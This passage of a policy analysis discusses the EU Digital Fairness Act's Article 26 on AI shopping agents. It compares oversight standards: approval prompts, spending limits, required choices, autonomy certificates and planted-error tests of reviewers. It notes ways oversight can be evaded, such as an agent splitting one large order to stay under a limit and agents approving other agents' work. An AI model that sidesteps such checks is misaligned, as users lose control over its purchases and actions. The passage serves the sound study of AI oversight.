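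Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, had pushed for rules like these, arguing that consumer law has to work when machines carry out the transactions (Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*). He now welcomes the rules on shopping agents as a way to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Article 26 gives consumers control over the setting, but how much control they have over the purchases will depend on how they respond to the prompts.

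### Reactions to the proposal

Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's proposed power to add dark patterns to the banned list without new legislation, but they think the power should cover the whole list, including offline practices. They also object to the act's title, because the act would cover ordinary shops as well as digital services. Neither criticism matters much for assistants, whose interfaces are all digital, but the power to update the list matters more because companies may find new ways to steer people toward letting an agent act alone. They leave the rules on AI agents for later analysis.

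Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights objects that the proposal leaves the work to users. Her main example is Article 17, which deals with addictive features mostly by requiring an off switch. The Commission had considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer's experience.

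She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred such features to be opt-in. Because that figure leaves out respondents who didn't want EU action, it is weak evidence of what consumers in general want. Her central point is still well supported, because research on defaults suggests that many people will never use the off switch.

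Her article excludes the rules on agents, but the objection partly applies to them. Under Article 26, before consumers have seen the agent make any purchases, they must predict which ones they will want to check. Later, they must notice for themselves when the setting no longer suits them.

BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organization, asked for a broader duty of "fairness by design and by default". DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, had argued that a blanket "fairness by design" duty would create vague standards. That criticism is fair if the duty is meant to determine an assistant's permissions. A company could argue that auto mode is the fair default because it catches more dangerous commands, while a consumer group could argue that permission prompts are the fair default because they let people decide.

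Industry's main complaint about the Digital Fairness Act is that it duplicates existing EU rules. Before the proposal was published, the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns* (Peters, 2026) that the EU should strengthen enforcement of its existing rules. It repeated the complaint on the day of publication in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026). Three retail associations also want legislators to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (EUbusiness, 2026). Games companies have been harsher. *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026) reports that two trade bodies used those words to describe the limits on loot boxes and virtual currencies, which are unrelated to agents.

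The complaint is fairly convincing on dark patterns. Even Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design, though she says this hasn't stopped it from spreading. The complaint is much weaker on AI agents. The EU's main oversight rules cover high-risk systems and significant decisions about people, and neither set of rules determines when a shopping agent must check with the user. DIGITALEUROPE nevertheless claimed in October 2025 that where automation is involved, safeguards on human oversight "are already guaranteed". Busch says the proposal closes gaps in this area, including one on AI shopping agents.

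### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues, whose five levels of autonomy describe the user's role, propose that a third-party body issue "autonomy certificates" to the developers of agents. Other developers, and other agents, could use a certificate to learn how an agent behaves. Feng and colleagues suggest using certificates to assess risk, design safety frameworks and build systems in which several agents work together.

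A certificate could help a company that wants to connect its ordering system to an outside agent. If the agent is certified at level 4, where the user approves important actions, the company knows the agent is built to stop before placing a large order. If the agent is certified at level 5, the company may want to add its own check.

A certificate of an agent's autonomy level is less useful as evidence that a person is checking. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI", so the approver of a level 4 agent could be another agent. At Bashi AI, a certificate for the agent that wrote the code wouldn't have shown that other agents were approving the code.

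Certificates are also awkward to apply to products with several modes, such as Claude Code. A certificate would have to cover each mode separately, and the default mode is the one that matters for most users.

### Which standards have a sponsor

Future standards could take at least five forms. Some have a named sponsor, while others are only logical options:

| Standard | Sponsor |
|---|---|
| Ask first by default, whatever the action | None apparent |
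| Ask only about consequential actions | The Commission, as one choice in Article 26 and as a duty for conflicted agents; Zhou and colleagues, for high-stakes actions |
| Make both options equally easy | The Commission, for refusals in general; the US Federal Trade Commission, for Amazon Prime |
| Require a choice, with nothing preselected | The Commission, for agents that conclude contracts |
| Prove by test that reviewers catch planted errors | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, as advice to organizations; no proposed law |

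Autonomy certificates could support any of these standards, since they report how an agent behaves without requiring it to behave in a particular way.

### Requiring assistants to ask first

A law that made "ask first" the default for every action would expose many people to prompts they don't see now, especially newcomers. The Claude Code data suggest that many would soon bypass the prompts or write broad rules, and Anthropic's tester study suggests that those who kept the prompts might not catch many problems.

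Companies could comply by making assistants ask before acting, without improving oversight. For example, a prompt could show only the name of a script, or include a large button that approves all similar actions from then on. To prevent this, the law would have to regulate what prompts show and which options they include, as well as the default.

The time users spend on approvals depends on how often the assistant acts. People took 33 seconds over Hossain and colleagues' fullest preview. At that rate, a developer with 40 prompts a day would spend 22 minutes a day on them, while a household whose agent makes five purchases a week would spend under three minutes a week. The household would also have less chance to become habituated. An ask-first default is therefore much easier to justify for shopping than for programming, so it is a little surprising that the Commission didn't choose one for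 Article 26.

A law that required companies to replace automated reviewers with prompts, or to let users approve whatever a reviewer had blocked, could make programming less safe, because more dangerous commands would probably run. A rule that let the reviewer block an action before anyone saw a prompt would avoid this.

### Asking only about consequential actions

Fewer prompts should reduce habituation, but the shorter list in Yan's study didn't improve detection. No study has run long enough to show whether it would after several weeks.

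Much depends on who decides what is consequential. Article 26 lets consumers set the criteria, most obviously a maximum price. With a $50 limit, the agent could buy both the lounge pass and the travel insurance from Yan's study without asking, even though about two-thirds of the participants who saw a prompt for those purchases refused them.

Writing rules may also make people less careful with the prompts that remain. In Yan's study, participants who wrote their own rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than those who saw every prompt. The groups may have differed in other ways, but this discouraging result comes from the closest existing test of Article 26's middle option.

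A company could also comply by suggesting a high limit, or by letting its agent split one large order into several small ones. Legislators could deal with splitting by applying the limit to total spending over a week. This standard takes little of users' time, but they bear the risk of every harmful action that falls below the limit.

### Equal effort and required choice

Nouwens and colleagues' experiment with cookie notices showed that rules making both options equally easy address a real problem. For assistants, such a rule would mean that switching prompts back on takes no more clicks than switching them off, and that users can delete an allow rule as easily as they created it. This would have almost no downside for users and would help those who already know what they want.

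Requiring approving and rejecting to be equally quick probably wouldn't make anyone read more carefully. Claude Code's prompts already meet that standard, and most testers still approved the dangerous command. A company can also satisfy the rule with two identical buttons under an uninformative description.

Requiring a choice does more than offering one in a settings menu, because it reaches people who would never open the menu. It should also reveal more than any preselected mode about how much users want to confirm, much as it did for organ donation in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment.

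Consumers may still want few prompts, particularly if they are asked while waiting for the agent to start. A hypothetical group of 100 consumers, each with an agent that attempts one unwanted purchase, shows how much oversight Article 26 might produce. If 40 choose to confirm every purchase, 40 set limits that trigger a prompt for half of their unwanted purchases, and 20 choose to confirm none, then 60 of the 100 unwanted purchases trigger a prompt.

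| Unwanted purchases stopped, out of 100 | If people catch 60% of what they see | If people catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone confirms every purchase | 60 | 14 |
| Consumers choose, as in the example | 36 | 8 |

The catch rates, which come from Yan's study and Anthropic's tester study, affect the result more than the choice of standard does. Attentive people who choose for themselves stop more purchases than inattentive people who must confirm everything. The example may be unfair to Article 26, because people who choose to confirm everything are probably more careful than average.

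The easiest way for a company to weaken a required choice is through its wording, such as offering "Fast and effortless" next to "Interrupt me every time" with neither option preselected. Such a screen might break Article 10 or the ban on undermining compliance, but a regulator would first have to notice it and show that the labels were likely to distort people's choices. Testing the same screen with neutral labels on a few thousand users would provide that evidence cheaply. If a company words the options honestly, the requirement only adds one screen for users.

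### Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors

All the standards above regulate what appears on the screen. A test with planted errors measures whether anyone catches a harmful action, and it is the only one of the five standards that an inattentive reviewer would fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends such tests, but nobody appears to have proposed requiring a passing score before an assistant can be sold. A certifying body like the one Feng and colleagues describe could run the test, but the certificates they propose cover how agents behave, not how well people supervise them.

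The result would depend heavily on how the company set up the test. People caught far more in Wauters's game, where they expected threats, than in Anthropic's experiment, where they didn't. A company could raise its score by planting many errors, making them obvious and telling reviewers to expect them. The company should also have to report how many harmless actions reviewers rejected.

Small tests would be nearly useless. A team that catches six of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 30% to 85%. To show with reasonable confidence that a true rate of 60% is above 50%, a company would need about 90 planted errors:

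1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 90) ≈ 0.10

That is manageable for a company with thousands of users. If one prompt in 100 were a plant, a developer who gets 40 prompts a day would see two in a working week, and reading both carefully would take about a minute. The larger problem may be a loss of trust, because people who know that some warnings are fake could start to dismiss real ones. Telling users about each plant as soon as they answer it would help, and would show them what they missed.

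A standard based on detection would probably favor automated reviewers. If the law measured only the share of harmful actions stopped, Anthropic could submit auto mode's 89% and drop the prompts. That seems reasonable for commands that are dangerous whoever the user is. But testers can plant only errors that they can recognize themselves. They can insert a command that wipes a disk, but they can't easily insert an ordinary-looking purchase that a particular customer didn't want, because only the customer knows it's unwanted. A company could therefore pass the test and still do badly on the mistakes that users are best placed to catch.
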